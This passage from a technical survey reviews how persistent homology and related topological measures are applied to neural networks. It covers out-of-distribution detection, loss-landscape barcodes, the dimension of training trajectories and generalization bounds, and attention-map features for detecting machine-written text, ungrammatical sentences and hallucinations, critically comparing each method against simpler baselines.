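If a network simplifies only the kind of data it was trained on, unfamiliar inputs should stay more complicated. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They drew random batches of 150 images, took the 512 activations just before the final classifier, and computed the average length of the H0 bars. One network was trained on MNIST, with EMNIST as the unfamiliar data, and the other on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the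 unfamiliar data. The table gives the 95% intervals over 50,000 batches.

| Images | Network trained on MNIST | Network trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.00–1.12 | 1.45–1.59 |
| Test | 1.00–1.11 | 1.53–1.72 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.30–1.46 | 2.27–2.46 |

The separation is clear, but longer H0 bars only mean that unfamiliar images lie farther apart in this layer. Datta and colleagues did not compare their measure with simpler detectors such as nearest-neighbor distances. They also examined only one layer, so they could not tell whether earlier layers had simplified the topology.

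The number of classes is another possible explanation. A batch of 150 images has about 15 from each class of CIFAR-10 but only one or two from each class of CIFAR-100. Images with few similar images in the batch will tend to have longer edges, whether or not they are familiar. Drawing the unfamiliar images from just ten classes would be an easy control. A practical detector would also have to score single images, as topological uncertainty does, rather than batches of 150.

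Tenison, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *AdaBet*, used loops in a pretrained network's activations to choose which layers to retrain for a new task. They reasoned that the classes are still tangled in a layer with many loops, so retraining it would help most. Their method divides the number of loops in each layer's activations by the number of activations, then retrains the 10% of layers with the highest ratios. Choosing the layers requires no labels or gradients.

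AdaBet's average accuracy over 16 combinations of network and data set was 76.26%, compared with 73.75% for retraining only the last few layers and 71.79% for retraining everything. It beat last-layers retraining in 13 of the 16 combinations, though two of the four networks tested on bird photographs account for about half of the average gain. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 2.5%, but its conclusion gives it as 5%. AdaBet's peak memory use was about 40% lower than that of full retraining and about the same as that of retraining the last few layers.

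It is unclear how much the loops contribute. Tenison and colleagues report that β0 always equaled the number of inputs, which suggests that they counted every bar regardless of its length. If so, most of the loops they counted may be short-lived. Dividing by the number of activations could also account for much of the result. In VGG16, for example, the first convolutional layer has 32 times as many activations as the last. Counting clusters with an ordinary clustering algorithm gave a similar but coarser ranking of the layers. The main accuracy comparison does not include selecting layers by cluster count, by size alone or at random.

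Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, use only H0 and leave out loops. For each layer, their tool draws how groups of activations merge as the threshold rises, which is in effect single-linkage clustering, and labels each point by class so that a user can see at which layers the classes separate. They argue that a loop describes the shape of a single class and has no bearing on whether that class is apart from the others, which fits Petri and Leitão's objection. Athreya and Rosen also report patterns linked to class separation and to robustness against noise and model compression.

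## The topology of loss landscapes and training trajectories, 2020 onward

The loss landscape represents each possible setting of a network's weights as a point whose height is the loss. Researchers have used persistent homology to measure how hard it is to leave a minimum of this landscape, and to estimate the dimension of the path that the weights follow during training. In large networks, measuring minima this way amounts to searching for low-loss paths, which other researchers do without topology. The dimension of the training path often correlates with the generalization gap, but in the most careful comparison, the size of the final weights correlated more strongly with the gap.

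### How a minimum gets a bar

The sublevel set at height c contains every weight setting θ with loss L(θ) ≤ c. As c rises, a new piece appears at each minimum, and pieces merge at the passes between valleys. Each merger ends the bar of the piece with the shallower minimum.

For example, a curve might have minima at heights 0 and 0.3, with a barrier of height 1 between them. One piece appears at c = 0 and another at c = 0.3. They merge at c = 1, so the shallower minimum has a bar from 0.3 to 1, of length 0.7, while the deeper minimum's bar never ends.

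Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, give an equivalent definition in terms of paths. The bar of a minimum p ends at

death(p) = min over paths from p to a lower point of (the highest loss on the path).

The length of the bar is therefore the smallest climb needed to get from p to a point with lower loss. A bar does not always end at the nearest barrier. If the loss along a line has minima of height 0, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order, with barriers of height 1 and 0.8 between them, the middle minimum's bar ends at 0.8. The bar of the minimum at 0.3 ends at 1, the height of the barrier on the far side of the middle minimum.

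The bars have an advantage over curvature because stretching the weight space doesn't change them. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the output. This rescaling makes the valley around a minimum steeper in some directions and flatter in others, but every barrier keeps its height.

### When the landscape has no barriers

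Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, had already studied whether sublevel sets are connected, without computing barcodes. If the sets are connected at every height, every strict local minimum is global. Freeman and Bruna proved that the sets are connected at every height for deep linear networks (networks without a nonlinear function) when the loss has no penalty on the weights and the hidden layers are wide enough.

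ReLU networks can have loss barriers between good solutions. In Freeman and Bruna's example, a network with two hidden neurons fits its data almost perfectly, and still does when the two neurons are swapped. Any path between these two parameter settings must pass through one where the neurons' incoming weights are proportional, which raises the loss to at least 1/2.

Freeman and Bruna proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a particular penalty on the weights, barriers become small as the layer gets wider. Any two weight settings with loss at most λ can be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds max(λ, ε), where ε depends on the data and falls as the network gains redundant neurons. In the barcode, a minimum above ε has a bar of length zero, and every other finite bar ends by ε. They also searched for paths between networks trained on images and text. The sublevel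 sets appeared connected throughout training, but the paths became more curved as the loss fell.

### Barcodes of small networks

Barannikov and colleagues computed approximate barcodes for networks small enough to sample the whole region of interest:

1. Draw random weight settings from a box, compute the loss at each, and link nearby settings.
2. Add the settings in order, from the lowest loss to the highest.
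3. If a new setting has no neighbor among those already added, start a bar.
4. If all such neighbors belong to one piece, add the setting to that piece.
5. If they belong to several pieces, merge the pieces and end every bar except that of the piece with the lowest minimum.

Once the links exist, this takes time proportional to N log N for N settings. The team tested the algorithm in up to 15 dimensions and with up to 100 million points. In 15 dimensions, that many points is equivalent to a grid with only 3.4 points along each axis. Sparse sampling can miss a narrow valley, or make a point look like a minimum because no lower point nearby was sampled.

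The networks had one to three hidden layers of two or three neurons and learned a wavy function of one variable. The bars ended at losses between 0.55 and 0.65 with one hidden layer of two neurons, between 0.35 and 0.45 with two such layers, and between 0.1 and 0.3 with three. Barannikov and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't get stuck at a high local minimum, because all the minima and their passes lie near the bottom of the landscape.

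A bar that ends below 1 looks low against the maximum loss in the box, which was around 200 or higher, but a larger box would contain even worse weights and make the same bar look lower still. The effect of depth is also hard to interpret. Deeper networks have more weights and can fit the function better, so their bars could descend simply because their minima do. Bar lengths better measure how hard it is to escape a minimum, but the published ranges don't give them.

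### Larger networks and mode connectivity

For larger networks, sampling a box with millions of dimensions is infeasible. The team instead proposed starting with a path from one minimum to a lower one and moving it downhill, using only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path. The highest loss on the final path estimates where the bar ends.

In *Loss barcode*, Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, using five image datasets and one multilingual text dataset. They report that the bars shrink as networks get deeper and wider, and that longer bars are in some cases associated with larger generalization errors.

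This method is closely related to mode connectivity, the direct search for low-loss paths between trained networks. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. separately found, without computing barcodes, that curved paths of nearly constant loss often join networks trained from different starting points, even when the loss rises sharply along the straight line between them.

Both approaches give only upper bounds on barriers. If the loss stays below 0.4 along a path, the barrier is no higher than 0.4, provided the researchers checked the loss closely enough along it. A failed search doesn't show that the barrier is higher, since a better path might exist. The estimated bars also depend on which minima they found, because an undiscovered lower minimum might be easier to reach. The barcode pairs each minimum with the lowest barrier on the way to a lower minimum and summarizes many paths compactly,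 but the evidence about any particular barrier still comes from the path search.

### Merge trees and slices of the landscape

Unlike a barcode, a merge tree records which pieces join. Suppose a landscape has minima at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with finite bars from 0.2 to 0.9 and from 0.4 to 0.7. The minimum at 0.4 might first join either the one at 0.2 or the one at 0. The barcode is the same in both cases, but the tree is different. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) summarizes such trees by counting minima and saddle points, and also measures the average bar length. In *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, Geniesse, Chen and colleagues draw the trees as flat pictures of hills and valleys. They found simpler topology for models that performed better.

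These studies usually compute the loss on a slice, a grid along a few chosen directions around a trained network. A slice can show that two points are connected, because a path within the slice is also a path in the full space. It can't show that they are separate. For example, the loss

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

is zero everywhere on a circle. Along the line y = 0, it has two minima with a barrier of height 1 between them, but in the plane one can walk around the circle without climbing at all. A minimum of the slice may also fail to be a minimum of the full landscape, because the loss can still fall in a direction that the slice omits.

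*Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in networks that predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. Valleys that looked separate in a three-dimensional slice were parts of one valley in five dimensions. The software can add directions, but the computation grows quickly. With 11 points per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 121 points and a five-dimensional one has 161,051. Five dimensions are still very few for a network with millions of weights, so some of the remaining barriers may also disappear in higher dimensions.

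They summarize a merge tree with a score called SMAD, which averages over all k minima in the slice:

SMAD = (1/k) Σ (pᵢ/R) · (wᵢ/N).

Here pᵢ is the height from a minimum to the saddle where its branch joins the tree, R is the range of losses in the slice, and wᵢ/N is the share of grid points in that minimum's basin. A low score is supposed to mean a smooth landscape. In an image classifier, adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged, reduced the average score about 40-fold, from 0.0057 to 0.00015. But the spread across runs without skip connections was ±0.0098, larger than their average, so a few runs may account for most of the difference.

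In the most striking result, SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.928 with the error of six networks on a new experimental data set. The networks predict the selectivity of chemical catalysts. The code is public, but six networks are a very small sample, and ordinary test error has a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the same outcome, calculated from the published, rounded values.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict each network's error on the new data, using the results from the other five networks. Adding SMAD to the ordinary test error reduced the prediction error from 0.135 to 0.020. But test error alone was an unusually poor baseline, since always guessing the average error of the other five networks would have given a prediction error of about 0.04.

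On QM9, a collection of molecular properties, SMAD was not significantly correlated with the difference in performance between two architectures. The Hessian trace, which sums the curvature in all directions, was significantly correlated with it (rank correlation −0.77 over ten properties). Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that less curved landscapes go with better accuracy. However, their published values show that each architecture tended to do relatively better on properties where its own trace was relatively larger, which is the opposite relationship. The errors also have different units for different properties, so ranking the performance gaps across properties is hard to justify.

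The best case for a separate topological measure comes from a language model early in its training. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the topological measure SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 while the Hessian trace rose from 534 to 5,413, so the valley became steeper but had less internal structure. This evidence comes from a single training run and a two-dimensional slice with 121 points.

### The dimension of a training trajectory

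Training leaves a trail of weight settings, one per step. Even after the loss has settled, the weights keep moving, because each step uses a different random batch of examples. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, treated this trail as a point cloud and measured its dimension with H0. They raise each bar length to a power α and add up the results:

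E_α = Σ (bar length)^α.

The persistent-homology dimension is the smallest α beyond which this sum stays below some fixed limit, no matter how many points one samples from the set. For bounded sets, it equals the box dimension, which measures how fast the number of balls needed to cover the set grows as the balls shrink.

In practice, they set α = 1, so the sum is the total length of the spanning tree. They compute this length for samples of increasing size and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of the number of points. If the slope is m, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m). When ten times as many points make the tree about 3.16 times as long, the slope is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. If the tree becomes about 4.64 times as long, the dimension is 3. Doubling every distance doesn't change the slope, so the estimate reflects more than the size of the training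 steps.

The theoretical result is an upper bound on the largest difference between the training loss and the expected loss on new data at any point of the trajectory W. For a sufficiently large number n of training examples, with probability at least 1 − γ,

difference ≤ 2B √( [(dim W + 1) log²(nL²) + log(7M/γ)] / n ).

The bound assumes that the loss never exceeds B and that its values at any two weight settings differ by at most L times the distance between them. The constant M limits how strongly the region covered by the trajectory can depend on the training data. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, which makes it attractive for very large networks.

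With n = 50,000, a dimension of 2, a 5% chance of failure, and B, L and M all equal to 1, the bound is about 0.17. That would be informative for a loss between 0 and 1, but these constants are favorable guesses, and M is especially hard to know. The theorem also concerns an idealized continuous path that nobody observes. Any finite set of points has dimension zero, so the experiments use the 200 or 1,000 recorded steps to estimate the dimension of that path.

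Birdal and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several learning rates and batch sizes. Networks whose training trajectories had a lower dimension generally had smaller generalization gaps. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the strength of this relationship varied a lot across three batch sizes. The Kendall coefficient between dimension and generalization gap was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means no agreement.

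They also estimated the dimension over a moving window of recent steps and added it to the loss of a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Test accuracy improved most at learning rates where ordinary training worked poorly.

### Learning rates and weight norms

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, asked whether the correlation came from the training settings. They trained networks to convergence with six learning rates and six batch sizes, then recorded 5,000 further steps for each network. They tested both the ordinary dimension and a version that Dupuis and colleagues introduced in 2023, which removes the assumption about L. This version defines the distance between two sets of weights as the average difference in their losses on individual training examples.

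The table gives rank correlations with the generalization gap. The weight norm is the length of the final weight vector, and the last column uses only the learning rate divided by the batch size.

| Network and data | Ordinary dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
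| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

In the house-price tests, the weight norm had the strongest relationship with the gap. In the other tests, its relationship with the gap was at least as strong as either dimension's. The norm can be computed in one line of code, but the sign of the relationship changes between regression and classification, so one would need to know the sign in advance. For the image classifiers, two numbers chosen before training predicted the ranking almost perfectly.

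Tan and colleagues then controlled for the learning rate at each batch size. For most batch sizes, the learning rate could explain the correlation between the ordinary dimension and the generalization gap. The correlation for the loss-based dimension was less affected. However, a high learning rate may improve generalization by producing a simpler trajectory, and this test has little power to detect such an effect if the learning rate almost completely determines the dimension.

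A cleaner test is to start training from a deliberately bad point, which produces networks that generalize worse than those started at random. A useful measure should assign these networks a higher dimension, but neither version did so for a five-layer network on MNIST or a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Neither tracked the generalization gap when Tan and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network, either. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because it gives only an upper bound, and a lower-dimensional trajectory can still have a larger gap than a higher-dimensional one. But they do count against using the dimension to choose between networks.

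### Bounds for a finite number of steps

Andreeva and colleagues dealt with the gap between continuous theory and actual training in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024). Their bounds apply directly to the recorded steps. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives a basic form of the result, with probability at least 1 − ζ:

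gap ≤ 2Lδ + 2B √(2 log N_δ / n) + 3B √((I + log(1/ζ)) / 2n).

N_δ is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the steps, and I measures how much information the trajectory shares with the training data. The topological versions replace the number of balls with E_α or with positive magnitude. Magnitude is roughly the number of distinct points at a given scale, so two points count as nearly one when close together and nearly two when far apart.

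Topology can make little difference to the basic form of the bound. Covering a trajectory of 5,000 steps never takes more than 5,000 balls, however small they are. With 50,000 training examples and B = 1, the middle term is then at most about 0.037, and the first term can be made as small as one likes. A better description of the trajectory's shape can reduce only that 0.037. Any serious overfitting has to show up in I, which is intractable to compute for real networks.

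*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces the term I with stability, a measure of how much the outcome of training changes when the training data changes. This improves the theory but doesn't answer the objection about learning rates.

Andreeva and colleagues partly address that objection by reporting better results than the persistent-homology dimensions on a granulated Kendall coefficient, which compares networks at fixed values of the training settings and averages the results. But a high granulated coefficient is not enough to answer it, because the two dimensions in Tan's MNIST experiments had coefficients between 0.73 and 0.90 and still failed a stricter test, which detected no remaining dependence on the gap once the training settings were known.

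Later papers mostly extend the positive results. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that E₁ and two versions of positive magnitude correlate very well with the generalization gap of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects generalization to chaotic motion late in training and cites the consistent correlations of E_α as evidence that this motion has meaningful structure. The bad-starting-point experiment would be a useful test of both claims because it changes how well a network generalizes without relying on a different learning rate or batch size.

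## The topology of attention maps in language models, 2021 onward

An attention map describes how a trained language model processes a particular text, so every text produces its own graphs. Since 2021, researchers have used the topology of these graphs to detect machine-written text, ungrammatical sentences and hallucinations, meaning statements that neither the source text nor the facts support. These topological features often predict well, but in a November 2026 study with matched baselines, plain averages of the same attention weights scored higher than H0 at judging grammar. A topological score for hallucinations has beaten several plain attention features, but its developers did not report comparing it with the plain feature it most resembles.

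### From an attention map to a barcode

Each row of an attention map lists the weights that one token gives to every token, including itself. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, turned the map into a graph by choosing a threshold and joining two tokens if the weight in at least one direction reached it. Suppose a head produces these weights for three tokens:

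| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| From B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| From C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The larger attention weight is 0.7 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. At a threshold of 0.5, only A and B share an edge, so β0 = 2 and β1 = 0. At 0.35, all three tokens are connected. At 0.25, the last edge closes a cycle, so β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. If the distance between two tokens is one minus the weight, the finite H0 bars end at 0.3 and 0.6.

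The number of cycles has a simple meaning here. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, count cycles with the same formula as for the loops in a network's connections, but allow for several pieces:

β1 = edges − tokens + β0.

Once we know the number of tokens and connected components, β1 adds only the number of token pairs with strong attention between them. A histogram of the attention weights would give much the same information.

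For the 2021 study, Kushnareva's team computed features for the heads of BERT, an early language model, and trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on them. The threshold features were β0, β1, the number of edges, and two counts that depend on the direction of attention. The barcode features included the sum, mean, variance and entropy of the bar lengths. The template features measured how close each graph was to a fixed pattern, such as every token attending to the previous token or to punctuation. For a graph with edges E and a template with edges E′, the distance is

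d = √(|E △ E′| / (|E| + |E′|)),

where E △ E′ contains the edges found in only one of the two. If each has ten edges and they share six, the distance is 0.63. Template distances are not topological, because they depend on which token is where.

### Machine-written text

Kushnareva and colleagues tested these features on three balanced collections of human- and machine-written text, using at most the first 128 tokens of each text. The generators were two sizes of GPT-2 and the news generator GROVER. These models and BERT are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50.

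| Classifier | Web text, GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews, GPT-2 XL | News, GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Linear layer on unchanged BERT | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| BERT, fully trained on the task | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Threshold features | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode features | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Template features | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

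A linear classifier using the combined features matched a fully trained BERT. But the template features beat the barcode features on all three collections. Leaving out the H1 barcodes and the directed cycles saved a lot of time and reduced accuracy only slightly, so loops contributed little to the classifier's accuracy.

The sum of the H0 bar lengths was enough to distinguish human from machine-written web text with 82% accuracy. The sum was usually larger for machine-written text, because BERT's attention was spread more evenly over those texts and concentrated on the spanning tree for human ones. The entropy of the attention weights would measure this spread directly, but the comparison does not include it.

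Kushnareva and colleagues also trained on text from GPT-2 Small and tested on text from three larger versions of GPT-2. The threshold features lost the least accuracy, though all four generators belong to the same family. The team found that the features retained information about sentence length and the depth of the syntax tree but lost most information about meaning.

### Grammatical acceptability

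CoLA is a collection of English sentences from the linguistics literature, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Most are acceptable, so researchers score classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for uninformative ones. In 2022, Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya trained BERT on CoLA, then fitted a logistic regression to the Betti numbers β0 and β1 at six thresholds. The regression scored higher than BERT's own classifier on the hidden test set (0.508 to 0.492) but lower on the public development set (0.549 to 0.559). On a spam collection, the regression scored 98.9% and BERT's classifier 98.7%, a difference of one message in 556.

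BERT had already been trained on labeled examples of each task when the Betti numbers were computed. These results show that a few counts per head preserve most of what BERT had learned, but they don't show that the shape of the graph matters.

*Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to several languages and to minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is acceptable. *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (2023) applied it to English and Russian and added features of directed graphs. Neither paper's scores are directly comparable with those of the November 2026 study, which used different features and a different evaluation.

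### H0 against plain attention statistics

In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) asked whether H0 predicts acceptability better than simpler summaries of the same attention maps. AlMarri defined the distance between each pair of tokens as one minus the average of their two attention weights, then reduced each head's H0 deaths to ten numbers, giving 1,440 features across 144 heads.

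The matched baseline used four numbers per head, or 576 in total: the averages of row entropy, self-attention, the largest weight in each row, and the difference between the two directions of attention. Each set of features went into its own logistic regression, with the same settings and 8,517 training sentences. AlMarri removed duplicates and any test sentence that was in BERT's training data. The table gives MCC on sentences from the same sources as the training sentences and on sentences from new sources.

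| Predictor | Same sources (521 sentences) | New sources (497 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT's own classifier | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| Sentence length | 0 | 0 |

H0 scored lower than the plain statistics on both sets, despite having 2.5 times as many features. On the new sources, the gap was 0.070, with a 95% interval from 0.140 in favor of the statistics to 0.001 in favor of H0, so it narrowly missed significance. The 0.107 gap between H0 and BERT is clearer. On the familiar sources, neither gap was significant.

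Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the 497 new sentences come from only six sources, one of which supplies 210 of them. When AlMarri resampled whole sources instead of single sentences, the interval for BERT's score widened from 0.464–0.623 to 0.290–0.673.

The classifiers based on length called every sentence acceptable, which is why they scored zero. The H0 features do contain the length, however, because the sum S of the deaths and their mean d̄ determine the number of tokens:

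n = 1 + S/d̄.

In the three-token example, S = 0.9 and d̄ = 0.45, so n = 3. A linear classifier can't compute this ratio, but a more flexible one could. On a task where length matters, it might then learn length from features described as topological.

Averaging the two directions also loses information. Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, each give a weight of 1/3 to every token, including themselves. If 0.2 of A's attention then shifts from C to B, 0.2 of B's from A to C, and 0.2 of C's from B to A, every pair still averages 1/3. Both H0 deaths therefore stay at 2/3, but the average difference between directions rises from 0 to 0.27. AlMarri doesn't claim that this loss of information explains the gap in scores.

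H0 therefore gave no measurable gain in accuracy over the plain statistics. The result covers one version of BERT and one English data set, and AlMarri did not test whether adding H0 to the statistics improves a classifier. The released records lack the attention features and the predictions made from them, so nobody can recalculate those scores from the records. AlMarri also did not test loops (β1), though in the 2022 study β1 was largely a count of edges, which is itself a plain attention statistic.

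### Tying an answer to its prompt

Many language models answer questions from documents placed in their prompts, and hallucinate when the answer departs from those documents. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, introduced a detector called TOHA, which measures how strongly attention ties the answer to the prompt:

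1. Set the distance between two tokens to one minus the attention weight.
2. Change all distances between prompt tokens to zero.
3. Add up the H0 bars. The sum is the length of the shortest forest that attaches every answer token to the prompt.
4. Divide by the number of answer tokens.
5. Average the result over at most ten heads, chosen because hallucinated answers scored higher than supported ones on a small labeled set.

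Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives 0.6 of its attention to a prompt token, the second gives 0.5 to the first, and all other weights between different tokens are smaller. The forest has edges of length 0.4 and 0.5, so the score is 0.45.

Here one could get the same score without topology, except when a later answer token provides a shortcut. These models attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so joining each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most always produces a valid forest. TOHA's score is therefore at most the average length of those edges. Suppose the first answer token's largest attention weight on the prompt is 0.1, and the second answer token gives 0.5 to the first and 0.4 to the prompt. Joining each token to the earlier token it attends to most gives a total length of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The shortest forest connects the first token to the prompt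 through the second, for a total of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The two methods always agree for one-token answers.

The table gives AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, for LLaMA-2-13B, the largest model in the study. SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with 20 more answers to the same prompt. Maximum entropy measures the model's uncertainty as it writes. The linear probe and TOHA each had 100 labeled examples.

| Method | MS MARCO (long answers) | News summaries | CoQA (conversation) | SQuAD (reading) | XSum (short summaries) |
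|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

TOHA did best on four of the five data sets and needs only one answer per question. It was less dominant on newer models. On CoQA, SelfCheckGPT beat it by 0.95 to 0.84 with LLaMA-3.1-8B, and maximum entropy beat it by 0.85 to 0.79 with Qwen2.5-7B. The probe is at a disadvantage because 100 examples are very few for fitting a large set of weights, though TOHA is meant for settings with few labels.

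Bazarova and colleagues also trained classifiers on attention features from every head. With Mistral-7B, their divergence scored 0.86 on MS MARCO and 0.98 on CoQA, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for attention entropy. Standard topological features scored 0.67 and 0.69, again below a simple statistic. In a separate comparison that selected heads as TOHA does, the divergence scored 0.90 on CoQA with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.76 for the ratio of attention on the prompt to attention on the answer.

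These are the strongest results for a topological feature of attention, but they depend heavily on separating the prompt from the answer. When the team used the spanning tree of the whole graph, AUC on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another. A matched baseline would keep the separation and average each answer token's strongest attention to an earlier token. If this baseline did as well as TOHA, the forest would be unnecessary.

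The chosen heads transfer fairly well between data sets. With Mistral-7B, heads selected on any of the five data sets gave statistically similar results on the two summary data sets, although the AUC was only about 0.6 to 0.66. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, TOHA reached an AUC of 0.71 with Mistral-7B and 0.80 with LLaMA-2-13B, while the best baseline reached 0.70 with each model.

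*CodeTD* (2026) applies the same idea to computer code, on the hypothesis that hallucinated code has weak attention links to the prompt. It uses topology because any single threshold would be arbitrary, and changing the threshold slightly can abruptly alter the graph.

### Loops that last across layers

TOHA treats each head separately. Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, instead averaged the heads in each layer, kept the strongest 10% of the weights as edges, and followed loops from one layer to the next. An ordinary filtration can't do this because it only adds edges, whereas attention links also disappear between layers. Zigzag persistence allows both. It passes from one layer's graph G1 to the next layer's graph G2 through their union:

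G1 ⊆ G1 ∪ G2 ⊇ G2.

Repeating this step through the network gives a barcode in which each bar shows the layers over which a loop persists. Samaga and colleagues converted the barcode to a 32 × 32 image and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to detect hallucinations.

The main results come from the best of several random seeds. The table also lists the five-seed average and the best baseline. Humans labeled the passages in FAVA, while an AI model labeled the answers to the questions in the other two datasets.

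| Data and model | Best run | Average run | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 |

On NQ-Open, HalluZig's average run did worse than a classifier trained on eigenvalues of the attention matrix or of its graph. On FAVA, HalluZig beat its baseline, but that baseline is a self-attention score that isn't trained on labels, so the comparison is uneven.

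HalluZig most needs a control for text length. If each layer keeps a fixed share of its edges, text length almost determines the number of loops. A 100-token text has 4,950 pairs of tokens. Keeping 10% leaves 495 edges and, if the graph is connected, 495 − 100 + 1 = 396 loops. A 200-token text would have 1,791 loops. Fabricated answers can also be longer than factual ones. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) got an AUC of 0.63 from response length alone on their own test questions, and 0.757 from the model's per-token uncertainty.

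Samaga and colleagues compared the zigzag version with ordinary persistent homology computed separately for each layer. The zigzag version's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 12.78 points higher. Length can't easily explain this difference, since both versions should contain the same information about length, which suggests that changes between layers carry some information. Samaga and colleagues also trained the classifier on one model's attention and tested it on another's, using Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. It beat the untrained self-attention score by 3% in one direction and 7% in the other. But FAVA's labels belong to fixed passages that both models read, so the classifier may have relied partly on properties of the text.

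### Curvature without barcodes

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (September 2026), Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues start from Forman–Ricci curvature, a number for each edge that is low when information has few ways around that edge. Average curvature was lower for hallucinated answers in most of the late-layer heads they examined in LLaMA and Mistral. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, this difference appeared mainly in the last layer.

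Full curvature is expensive to compute, so the detector replaces it with two simpler quantities. One is the attention entropy of each head. The other, called mutual outgoingness, adds up the attention that two linked tokens give to other tokens. Since each token's weights sum to one, this is

2 − (self-attention of u) − (self-attention of v).

The detector therefore uses the entropy and self-attention of each head, which are two of the four plain statistics in AlMarri's baseline. The detector's features involve no barcodes, loops or pieces, although the paper's title includes the word "topological".

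The new topological features had an average AUC of 0.804 across two question sets, two sampling temperatures and four models, compared with 0.775 for eigenvalues of the attention graph and 0.773 for a method that generates several answers. They ranked first in 13 of the 16 settings. The baselines did not include a probe on hidden states.

The choice of labels and sampling settings can matter more than these differences. The eigenvalue method scored 0.589 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B in Samaga and colleagues' experiments, but 0.805 and 0.783 at the two temperatures Jalilifard and colleagues used. The two teams used different AI judges. Scores from separate hallucination papers are therefore a poor guide to which method is better.

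### Probes and graph neural networks

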